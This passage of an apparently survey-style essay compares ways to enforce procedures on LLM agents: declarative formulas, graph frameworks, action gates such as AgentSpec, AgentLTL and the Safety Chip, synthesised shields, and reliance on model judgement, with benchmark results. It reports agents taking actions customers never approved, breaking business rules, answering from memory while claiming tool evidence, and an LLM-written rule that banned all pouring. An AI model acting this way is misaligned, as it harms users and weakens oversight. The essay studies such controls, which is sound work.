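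The objection therefore applies to remote models, and it has weakened since 2024 because providers now commonly charge less for recently processed prompts. The extra requests still take time. In return, the program can run any Python code between two steps, and Crouse and colleagues acknowledge that this lets LMQL express a much wider range of behaviours than their own language.

### Graph frameworks

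A graph is a middle option between a loop and a formula. Its nodes are units of work, such as a call to the model, and its edges determine which node runs next. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* argues against frameworks that make developers define every branch and loop of the graph in advance. Graphs are easy to visualise, but they become cumbersome as a workflow grows more dynamic, and they often require learning a specialised language. The guide recommends a code-first approach, where a loop runs the model until it gives a final output, stops calling tools, fails or reaches a maximum number of turns.

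Chase, whose company makes the popular graph framework LangGraph, wrote his essay in reply and called this view misguided. In LangGraph, the developer declares the possible connections between nodes, but every node is an ordinary Python or TypeScript function, and so is every conditional edge, which picks the next node during the run. Chase also argued that OpenAI's own toolkit, the Agents SDK, is neither declarative nor imperative. It offers a ready-made agent with its logic hidden inside, a design that he said LangChain had tried in its early days and found to give too little control.

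OpenAI and LangChain each offer both graphs and code. OpenAI's *Agent Builder* is a visual canvas on which developers connect nodes into a workflow and then download it as code. LangChain's LangGraph has a second interface that uses ordinary `if` statements and loops and runs on the same underlying software as the graph interface. LangChain's *Choosing between Graph and Functional APIs* recommends the graph to developers who want to visualise a complex workflow or share data among many nodes.

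A LangGraph graph is thus partly a specification. Software can inspect it without running it, and compiling it checks for structural errors such as disconnected nodes. If every path to a refund node goes through an approval node, a developer can see that from the graph alone, whatever the conditional edges compute.

This only works if the steps have their own nodes. A simple tool-calling agent needs two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs whichever tool the model requested. The graph alternates between them until the model stops requesting tools. Approval and refund both happen inside the tool node, so the graph doesn't specify their order. It also doesn't constrain the model's text, which can still lack a thought or name a tool that doesn't exist. To enforce the ReAct order, a developer would need a separate node for each step, which would again require the eight requests.

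In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues make the opposite criticism of LangGraph to OpenAI's. They argue that it ties the workflow too closely to Python, which makes agents hard to maintain, and they propose a separate language for workflows.

### Scaffolds in plain English, and scaffolds that agents write

Pan and colleagues make a similar complaint about code in general. A scaffold often mixes prompts, parsers, retry rules and assumptions about a particular benchmark, so a small change in one place can alter behaviour elsewhere. They propose writing a scaffold's policy in English. The document specifies the stages, when to run a verifier, what evidence the agent must keep and when the run is complete. Tests, parsers and sandboxes stay in code because they have to be exact.

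They took three existing code scaffolds and described the policy of each one in English. An agent then received the description either as ordinary instructions or through a runtime, in which one agent reads the document and hands the work to others. All the tests used GPT-5.4 mini:

| Benchmark | Original code | English, as instructions | English, with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
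| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

The English versions did about as well as the code or better, and the plain instructions beat the runtime every time. On the software tasks they needed almost eight times as many input tokens as the code, but on the command-line tasks they needed less than half as many. The policy for the software tasks was 2,900 tokens long in English and 60,100 in code. That comparison favors the English, because the code also contains the exact operations that the English leaves to other programs.

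These results weaken the case that code produces better answers, but they don't affect its advantage in control, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may read "do not finalise without evidence" and finalise anyway, whereas a program that checks for evidence will reject every answer that lacks it.

The large gap on the command-line tasks may also be related to the origin of the code. It came from *Meta-Harness* (2026), which has a coding agent write scaffolds. The agent reads the source code, traces and scores of all earlier versions and proposes a new one. The system then tests it and stores the result for the next round. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent can draw on up to 10 million tokens of such records per evaluation. This search produced the scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6, and Pan and colleagues ran it with a different, smaller model.

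Automatic search can add the kind of structure a specification would impose. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), the search gave a small model a fixed plan, fewer tools and code that stops it from looping. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes work in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a function that tests whether a proposed action is legal, and the scaffold rejects any action that fails the test. It is uncertain how well such scaffolds transfer to new tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026) reports positive results on tasks not used in its search, but also cites an evaluation of several methods that found limited gains on new tasks.

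Crouse and colleagues wanted to spare developers from coding each new agent from scratch. That benefit shrinks if a coding agent can write the scaffold. But developers may then run code they have never read, which makes a short formula enforced by a separate program more useful as a check on that code.

### The PASS agent and the claim of faster design

Crouse and colleagues claim that their declarative approach "enables rapid design, implementation and experimentation". As a demonstration, they designed a new agent called PASS. It writes a thought, proposes several tool calls in a row, receives a single summary of all the results from a separate LLM call, and then answers.

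In their example, the agent has to find out which musician was born first, Yanka Dyagileva or Alexander Bashlachev. It proposes a search for each name, and the summary gives their birth years, 1966 and 1960. The two searches don't depend on each other, so the agent can propose both before seeing any result. This wouldn't work for the Milhouse question, where the agent chose to look up "named after" only because the first search had failed to explain the name.

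The printed specification doesn't permit this example because it has no "until" around the pair Action and Action Input, so the agent can make only one tool call per thought. The compiled machine would reject the transcript at the second search, where the transcript moves from Action Input to Action. The parentheses in the formula don't match either. Inserting "(until" before the pair fixes both errors, so the agent that produced the transcript probably used the corrected formula. This is the third published formula in this literature that differs from its description, which supports OpenAI's point that a specialised language has to be learned.

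Crouse and colleagues tested PASS with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, on HotpotQA, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Method | HotpotQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 29.3% | 15.8% | 74.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 35.0% | 64.6% | 69.4% |
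| ReAct | 28.7% | 53.8% | 44.1% |
| ReWOO, which plans all its tool calls in advance | 27.0% | 51.9% | 52.4% |
| PASS | 34.7% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| PASS without the summariser | 25.7% | 53.8% | 45.2% |
| Chain-of-thought, with PASS as a fallback | 38.5% | 64.7% | 72.6% |

The second-to-last row requires some inference. The paper's table of results without the summariser labels one row "PASS - No Summarizer" and leaves the next row unlabelled. The labelled row has exactly the same numbers as the complete PASS agent in the main table, so the unlabelled row must hold the results without the summariser. This matches the paper's text, which reports that summaries helped on HotpotQA and TriviaQA and hurt on GSM8K.

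PASS beat ReAct by 6 points on HotpotQA and almost 14 on TriviaQA, and was about level on GSM8K. Without the summariser, it fell 3 points behind ReAct on HotpotQA and was about level on the other two. The gain therefore came from the summariser, which the formula does not control. Ordinary code produces the summary, and the specification treats it as text from the environment. The result fits Chase's view that context matters most, because the summariser replaces raw Wikipedia text with the relevant facts. A developer could add the same call to the ReAct loop in a line or two, but Crouse and colleagues did not test ReAct with a summariser.

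Used alone, none of the agents beat chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought had an advantage, since Crouse and colleagues sampled five answers to each question for it and for direct answering, but gave the agents only one attempt. The agents were most useful as a fallback for chain-of-thought, and the choice of agent then made little difference. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought scored 37.8% with ReAct as the fallback, 37.0% with ReWOO and 38.5% with PASS.

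Every agent in the table ran in the same declarative framework, so the experiment compares agent designs and provides no evidence on whether a specification works better than a scaffold in code. Crouse and colleagues also did not measure how long any of the agents took to develop. Their specifications are short, and the same decoder runs all of them, so trying another order of steps is probably quick. Cheang and colleagues' four versions of one agent, which differed only in their rules, also suggest that such changes are quick.

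The nearest thing to a measurement is the length of the LMQL programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that their ReAct program has 22 lines, 63% fewer than the Python version, but their table lists 18 lines against 78, apparently because it swaps the figures with those for an arithmetic agent. The LMQL programs are much shorter either way, but the Python version had to do its own parsing, which today's tool-call interfaces make largely unnecessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also acknowledge that their claims about ease of use remain uncertain without a user study.

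LangChain, which offers both styles, recommends ordinary code for quick prototypes because developers can test an idea without first defining a graph and its shared data. Its documentation recommends the graph for new agents built on LangGraph.

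## The case for checking actions before they run

An agent's actions, such as issuing a refund, can have effects outside its context that its thoughts do not. Some developers therefore apply the specification only when the agent is about to act. They put a gate between the model and its tools, a program that checks each proposed call against the rules and either runs it or returns an error message to the model. In the Milhouse run, a gate would check only the search and the lookup.

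A gate needs only a finished tool call, so it works with any model, and a developer can switch models without rewriting the rules. It can also cover several agents that share the same tools, whereas a decoding monitor follows the text of one model. FORGE, a system described in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), enforces rules about earlier actions across several agents in this way.

A gate also never forces the agent to act. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a mask that allows only ten tool names is most likely to remove the option of calling no tool, which is sometimes the right choice.

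*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate with a single rule, that no call may write data before verification. It compared this gate with a scaffold that led the agent through fixed phases and restricted its actions in each. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Agent | Write calls before verification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold, no gate | 4.3% | 46.2% |
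| Scaffold with phases | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Gate | 0 of 467 | 49.0% |

The gate removed the violations without reducing completed tasks. It raised the cost per task from 0.9 to 2.2 cents because some runs became longer. The scaffold cut completed tasks by more than half and did not reduce the violations, so it was probably a poor example of its kind. A scaffold that withheld the write tools until verification would also have prevented the violations.

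### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day find a new colleague of the same name. This rule covers that case:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
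end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The check is a predicate, a function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the enforcement action pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed. A transfer to the son proceeds without asking the user. If a rule has several predicates, the software intervenes only when all are true.

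A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or have an LLM reconsider the plan in light of the violation. An action, a change in the environment or the end of the task can trigger a rule. The software hooks into LangChain's agent loop before an action, after its result and when the agent finishes.

The predicates are ordinary Python functions, and most of the difficulty is in writing them. For example, `is_to_family_member` is only as accurate as its list of accounts. The language has no temporal operators, so a developer who needs a rule about the order of actions has to write it inside a predicate, which receives the record of the run so far.

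Wang and colleagues first tested 25 rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests. They report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. According to their table, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts. Of the 89 unflagged attempts, 58 came from two of the 25 categories, and on inspection their code did not contain the requested fault. Without these two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. The researchers judged some of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so the rules also raised false alarms.

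In a second test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard, and with the rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios.

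Checking a predicate took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the code agent's runs took about 25 seconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 87% of the risky code. But one of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would also stop it from watering a houseplant.

### AgentLTL: the same rules for scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL, from July 2026, has the temporal operators that AgentSpec lacks. It also has quantifiers, which apply a rule to every item of a certain kind in the trace. To check that the agent closes every file it opens, the software collects the names of the opened files and checks a separate copy of the rule for each. It evaluates the recorded trace directly, so it needs no state machine with a state for every combination of open files.

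Developers can't simply copy rules between AgentLTL and Agent-C. In AgentLTL, "Before(search, cite)" is false if either call never happens, but the corresponding rule in Agent-C is true if the agent never cites anything.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

The same trace always gets the same score, which is not the case when an LLM acts as judge. For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from a correct run of each task, in six layers:

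| What the rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent took the right branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| It used the arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| All calls came in the right order | 4.0 |
| One particular call came before another | 3.0 |
| It made the right number of calls | 3.0 |
| All arguments were exactly right, including computed ones | 1.0 |

Suppose a task has one rule from each layer, for a total weight of 14.5. An agent that makes the right calls in the wrong order breaks the third and fourth rules and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. An agent that makes only an arithmetic slip breaks the last rule and scores 0.93. The authors chose the weights so that one wrong number would not greatly lower the score of an otherwise correct run. Other weights could rank the same agents differently.

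To enforce the rules before a call runs, the software adds the proposed call to the trace and checks every rule that an unfinished run can permanently violate. Elkoussy and Perez tried two ways of responding to a violation. "Block-and-warn" rejects the call and sends the model a warning, but if the model immediately repeats the same call, the software treats the repeat as deliberate and runs it. "Soft-block" has no such exception and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

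The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. Each model did 360 runs per setting:

| Model | Compliance without a gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
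| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest, gained most. The two Qwen models, which scored best without a gate, did slightly worse with block-and-warn. On average across all seven, compliance rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points. Soft-block averaged 0.75, because a model can't recover once the gate stops it. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models in the table, although the paper's text gives the number as four.

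No gate of this kind could guarantee a score of 1, because some rules can only fail at the end of a run. Most failures concerned order. Without a gate, the seven models got the complete sequence right in 11% to 69% of the checks, while six of them used the arguments from the prompt correctly in over 90%.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model. The reward was half compliance, a quarter correctness of the answer, and a quarter similarity to the correct run. After training on 300 simplified tasks, the model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. Its calls per run fell from 50 to 9. On two kinds of procedure that were not in the training data, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

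The reward combined three signals, so these results don't show how much the rules contributed. Still, a developer who uses one set of rules to train an agent, score it and block its actions avoids the risk that three separate versions become inconsistent.

### The Safety Chip, a gate for robots

Roboticists had good reason to check actions before a robot carried them out. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) built a safety check for robots that take instructions from an LLM. A person writes the safety rules in English, an LLM translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The software compiles the formulas into a state machine and, before each action, checks whether the state machine could still reach an accepting state afterwards.

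If not, the Safety Chip discards the action and tells the model why. Yang and colleagues argue that discarding alone isn't enough, because the model's probabilities stay the same and it will probably choose a similar action again. In their example, the task is to go to the toilet, but the robot has to enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom:

| Model's proposal | Gate's response |
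|---|---|
| Walk to the bathroom | Rejected: the living room comes first |
| Walk to the living room | Rejected: the bedroom comes first |
| Walk to the bedroom | Accepted |

They compared the Safety Chip with an agent that received the same rules in its prompt. The model in both was GPT-4, and each task had between one and five rules. These are the results for 20 household tasks in a simulator, with rules about the order of rooms:

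| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from translation errors. A gate with a wrong formula let some violations through and blocked permitted actions.

A later experiment used a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task. With more than five rules, the agent with the rules in its prompt broke at least one in every run. An agent that wrote its plan as code avoided violations in 40% of runs, and the Safety Chip avoided them in every run. These results come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and current models follow long lists of rules far better. The robot experiment was also small, with two tasks and two runs of each.

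### What shield synthesis adds

Gates differ in how far ahead they look. Suppose an agent maintains a website under three rules:

1. If it takes the site offline, it must bring it back online before the run ends.
2. It may bring the site back online only after a backup test has passed.
3. It may run the backup test only once.

The agent now proposes to take the site offline. Whether a gate allows this depends on the gate's criterion and on the state of the backup test:

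| Backup test | AgentLTL: has the call broken a rule? | Safety Chip, Agent-C: can the run still end well? | Synthesised shield: can the agent make sure that it ends well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Not run yet | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Failed | Allow | Block | Block |

If the test has failed, the agent can never bring the site back. AgentLTL's gate doesn't detect this, because it checks each rule separately and checks the first rule only after the run has ended. The Safety Chip and Agent-C check all the rules together and detect that no permitted ending remains.

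If the agent hasn't run the test yet, a good ending is still possible, since the test might pass. But if the test fails, the site stays down. Only the shield blocks the call in this case, and blocking it does little harm because the agent can run the test first. But in the earlier hotel example, a strict shield would have stopped the agent from taking any deposits.

A shield is a program that software constructs, or synthesises, from the rules before the agent starts. The construction uses the kind of game described earlier, between the agent and its environment, and works backwards:

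1. Mark every state in which the agent can no longer satisfy the rules, such as "offline, test failed".
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state. "Offline, test not run" is one, because the agent has to run the test and the test may fail.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.

The shield then blocks every call that could lead to a marked state.

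*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) shows that for rules in temporal logic, the worst-case running time of this construction grows doubly exponentially with the size of the rules. The finished guardrail needs little computation, since its work grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The method also needs a finite game, which is a problem for rules about arbitrary file names. Anand and colleagues therefore use a game for the order of calls and a solver for the arguments.

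In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) synthesised a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. They kept the game finite by encoding each action in 17 bits and the robot's surroundings in 20. An LLM translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into an action, and the shield checks that action against rules such as a speed limit on slippery ground. The shield replaces unsafe actions, for example changing a gallop across slippery ground to a trot at moderate speed.

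In 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps each, the robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when an LLM did. With the shield, it never broke them. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step. When the planning LLM also received an explanation of each correction, it repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often.

Replacing an action is reasonable for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second and can't wait for the model to reconsider. A customer service agent can usually wait, and it may be worse for the software to alter a payment than to refuse it.

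### One blocked call, handled in three ways

Anand and colleagues' travel agent has to check the distance before it books anything, but its first call books a train from Toronto to Chicago. A gate, a decoding monitor with backtracking and a token mask would all prevent the booking:

| | Gate with feedback | Monitor with backtracking | Token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the call? | It stays in the context but doesn't run | The software deletes it, back to the tool's name | The model can't write it |
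| What does the model learn? | Which rule it broke and which call to make first | Nothing, unless all its attempts fail | Nothing |
| What does it cost? | Another reply from the model, with a longer context | The deleted tokens and a check of each attempt | Working out the forbidden names and values before each reply |
| What access does it need? | The finished call | Control over the model's tokens | Control over the model's tokens |

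Anand and colleagues add that developers have to rebuild the mask for each model's tool-call format, and that a mismatch can make the model produce unexpected text.

A gate checks the agent's tool calls but not its text. It can block a refund, but it can't stop the agent from then telling the customer that the money is on its way. It also has nothing to block when the agent skips a call it should have made. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where certain functions are defined in 16 Python projects, then checked whether everything named in each answer had appeared in a tool's output. For the two larger models, about half of the answers were correct but failed this test, which suggests that the models often answered from memory. The test is crude, because a refusal passes automatically and the test's verdicts agreed with an LLM judge's little more often than expected by chance.

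A decoding monitor can follow the text as the model writes it, but it has to allow or block a tool call before the tools return results. If the model writes an identity check and an order lookup in the same reply, the monitor must allow or block the lookup before the identity check has run. A gate that checks each call before it runs can run the identity check first and use the result to allow or block the lookup. It also reads stored data just before the call runs, so the data has less time to change.

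Neither method can undo earlier actions. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Retrying is also risky because a call that seemed to fail may already have taken effect. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording the effects of each call before choosing between a retry, an alternative and a compensating action.

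### An experiment that could decide between them

A fair test would use the same model, tasks, rules and decision procedure, and change only how the software handles a forbidden call. It would need at least four versions: a gate and a decoding monitor, each with and without an explanation for the model. An evaluator independent of the rules would count the completed tasks. No such experiment appears to have been published by December 2026.

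The comparison of Agent-C with AgentSpec doesn't settle the question, because the two systems also use different rule languages. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* also compares backtracking with reprompting under identical rules, but neither version immediately gave the model a reason when a call was rejected.

MENTOR comes closest, since Anand and colleagues delivered the same rules either through a gate with feedback or through a token mask. These are the shares of tasks on which all five runs succeeded, for two sets of office procedures:

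| Model | Bank: no help | Bank: gate | Bank: mask | Healthcare: no help | Healthcare: gate | Healthcare: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

The gate did better in all eight comparisons, although the gaps for Qwen3.6 are within the margin of error. On another benchmark, the mask sometimes did better with Llama 3.1.

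The masked version also favoured useful calls and passed every finished call through the same gate, with the same advice, so it was not a pure decoding method. The mask therefore seems to have done harm on these tasks, perhaps because a model that can't write a forbidden call never triggers the message that explains the rule. Anand and colleagues could test this by giving the masked agent that message whenever the mask changed its choice.

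## The case for relying on the model

A developer can also write the procedure into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, without enforcing it. The original ReAct agents of Yao and colleagues worked this way, as do the default agents in τ-bench, which receive the company's policy only as text. Supporters expect training to keep making models better at following procedures, so that structure built for weaker models becomes useless or gets in the way. A capable model can also judge cases that nobody foresaw when writing the formula.

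### Scaffolds that strong models no longer need

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computation outperform, in the long run, methods that build in human knowledge. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports evidence of this for agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning tasks with leaderboards of human entries. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor to build a solution, and wins a medal if it ranks high enough.

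Developers of agents for such tasks have built increasingly elaborate scaffolds, with search trees, memory systems and teams of specialised agents. Brilliantov and colleagues kept the LLM, the hardware and the time limit the same and changed one part at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Let the model read files and run code itself, instead of writing a whole program in one reply | Largest improvement of all |
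| Switch between four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to improve | No significant difference |
| Drop the imposed search and let one session run for the full 24 hours | Highest medal rate |
| Encourage that session to hand work to subagents | Medal rate of 45.2%, against 55.7% without |
| Run three such sessions that can send each other messages | Medal rate of 33.3%, against 55.7% for one |

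They then compared the single session with four published scaffolds, and it matched or beat all of them with every large model they tried. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one scaffold was ahead on average, though within the margin of error. They argue that developers now train models specifically to work as coding agents, and that this training replaces what the scaffolds used to supply. The recorded runs fit this explanation, since the agent explored and refined solutions without an outside program directing it.

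The result weakens the claim that imposing steps leads to better answers. It is less relevant to rules, because these tasks had no policy for the agent to break. A developer who withholds the refund tool until an approval arrives does so to enforce a policy rather than to improve the agent's answers.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026) suggests that strong models can still benefit from outside help. Its agents all used GPT-5.6 Sol with the same information and general tools, but they performed differently depending on the procedures they were given. One small addition, called stop-and-report, raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze but had small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. The researchers had found earlier that a better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than the agent's design.

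*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why scaffolds can help. A scaffold may ask a model to extend a partial solution, check it, and go back if it fails. The model may manage each call but be too small to represent the combined computation, so reproducing the scaffold inside the model would take a larger one. Researchers have already trained models to backtrack and search on their own, so what models can do without a scaffold is changing. But a larger model may also benefit from a scaffold on harder problems.

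### Cases that no formula foresaw

The argument from judgement is strongest where the policy is long. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) describes a harder successor to the company's τ-bench, in which the agent works for a fictional bank whose rules fill 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to discover that the two policies interact and that the order of the requests matters. To enforce that order with a specification, a developer would have to find the interaction, write it as a formula, and keep the formula up to date as the bank changes its documents.

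Customers also change the situation partway through. Sierra gives the example of a customer who mentions a medical emergency, which may mean a different internal procedure applies. A state machine doesn't react to this unless its author included a state for emergencies. Sierra found that the strongest agents searched the documents again whenever the conversation took a new turn, while the weakest searched once at the start and worked with whatever they had found.

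This argument is strongest against a specification that prescribes the whole run, like Crouse and colleagues' formula for ReAct. A rule that only forbids certain actions leaves the model free to use its judgement everywhere else. But a prohibition can still be wrong in a particular case. If a customer's card has been closed, the rule that refunds must go back to that card blocks the sensible solution of refunding the customer another way, and a human has to step in. An unrestricted model could make that refund, but it could also make it for a customer who lied about the card being closed.

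Reading a long policy correctly is also still hard for models. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks, and even with the relevant documents supplied, the best result was about 40%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% while doing its own searching. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score, 51.3%, in the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same tasks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That list may lack the newest models, because the company dropped the test from its main index in September.

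Many models failed some tasks because they did everything required but also took an action the customer had not approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. A gate could prevent this with a rule requiring consent, provided the record of consent is reliable.

### The 2023 experiment

Crouse and colleagues tested in 2023 whether weaker models gain more from enforcement. They gave two ReAct agents identical prompts with zero to three worked examples. The fully specified agent had to follow the whole sequence of labels. The partly specified agent had states only for Thought, Observation and Final Thought, so only the prompt told it to name a tool, supply the tool's input and write an answer. The models were MPT-7b and MPT-30b, with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

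Accuracy in a selection of the 24 comparisons was as follows:

| Test | Model | Worked examples | Partly specified | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 7b | 0 | 10.2% | 29.8% |
| Fever | 7b | 2 | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Fever | 7b | 3 | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| HotpotQA | 7b | 1 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| HotpotQA | 30b | 3 | 15.4% | 16.8% |
| GSM8K | 7b | 3 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 30b | 3 | 25.5% | 29.9% |

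The fully specified agent did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions are the Fever rows with two and three examples, although Crouse and colleagues write in their text that the exceptions occurred with one and two examples. The differences in those rows are small, at two and four claims out of 500.

The largest gap, on Fever without examples, probably has little to do with reasoning. The partly specified agent gave none of the three permitted labels for 60% of the claims. If it had guessed at random on those claims, and the labels were equally common, it would have gained about 20 points, which is the entire gap. The full agent's 29.8% is slightly below what guessing would achieve.

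Crouse and colleagues concluded that weaker models benefited most. Averaged over the four prompts, the small model gained more than the large one on HotpotQA (4.1 points against 1.9) and Fever (4.7 against 1.1), but less on GSM8K (1.6 against 4.2). The small model solved so few GSM8K problems that it had little to gain from better-formed output, though its relative improvement was larger than the large model's.

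The experiment also changes two things at once. The full agent could only write the names of existing tools in its Action state, while the partly specified agent had no such state or restriction, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the order of steps and how much from valid tool names. The experiment measured correct answers but not how often each agent followed the steps. Because the models are so old, it is mainly useful as a first attempt at the right comparison.

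### How often current models break rules

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 that contained errors. They ran each task five times. An LLM judge checked the complete record of each run for violations of four rules: make no unauthorised changes, use the correct amounts, check identity, and resist attempts to get around the policy.

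The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained specifically for safety, because safety has improved noticeably while consistency between runs has improved little. This supports the view that training can replace some enforcement. So does the AgentLTL experiment, in which a small model followed the rules better after being trained on them.

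The university publishes detailed scores for individual models. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a comparison of two generations:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 67.7% | 79.5% |
| Runs without a violation | 92.3% | 93.6% |

The newer model failed about a third fewer tasks, but its violations fell by only a sixth, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a test. Other models did better. Of the 13 agents in Princeton's *Benchmark*, the two with the fewest violations followed the rules in 98% and 99% of runs. They completed 83% and 79% of the tasks, so they did not avoid violations by doing nothing.

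These figures are higher than in the Agent-C study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 conformed in about 70% of airline runs without enforcement. The two studies used different rules, tasks and judges, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. A different order often breaks no rule, but temporal specifications constrain order, and a few successful test runs don't cover every order an agent may use later.

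A second test covers office work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates business software such as email, calendars and customer databases. An agent must work out how to use the software, follow the company's rules and enter the correct data. Artificial Analysis runs a private version with 657 tasks. Each task has objectives to reach and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. Breaking any guardrail reduces the task's score to zero.

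In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that every model had broken business rules. The averages ranged from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Progress since then has been fast:

| Model and date of the figures | Objectives completed | Score after violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 73% | 48.6% |
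| Gemini 4 Neon, late 2026 | 94% | 79.3% |

The later figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. The gap between the columns gives a rough estimate of how many tasks had a violation. If the models completed as many objectives in those tasks as in the others, Claude Fable 5 broke a rule in about a third of its tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in about a sixth. (Claude Fable 5 passed some 18% of its tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.) Models less often complete every objective as well as avoiding violations. In September, GPT-6 Astra did both in 41.6% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 32.1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

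A low number of violations alone proves little. Gemma 3 27B, a small model from 2025, averaged zero violations, most likely because it changed very little in the simulated software. The test also grades only the final state of the data, so an agent that paid an invoice first and obtained the approval afterwards could pass, despite breaking the kind of rule that a temporal specification enforces.

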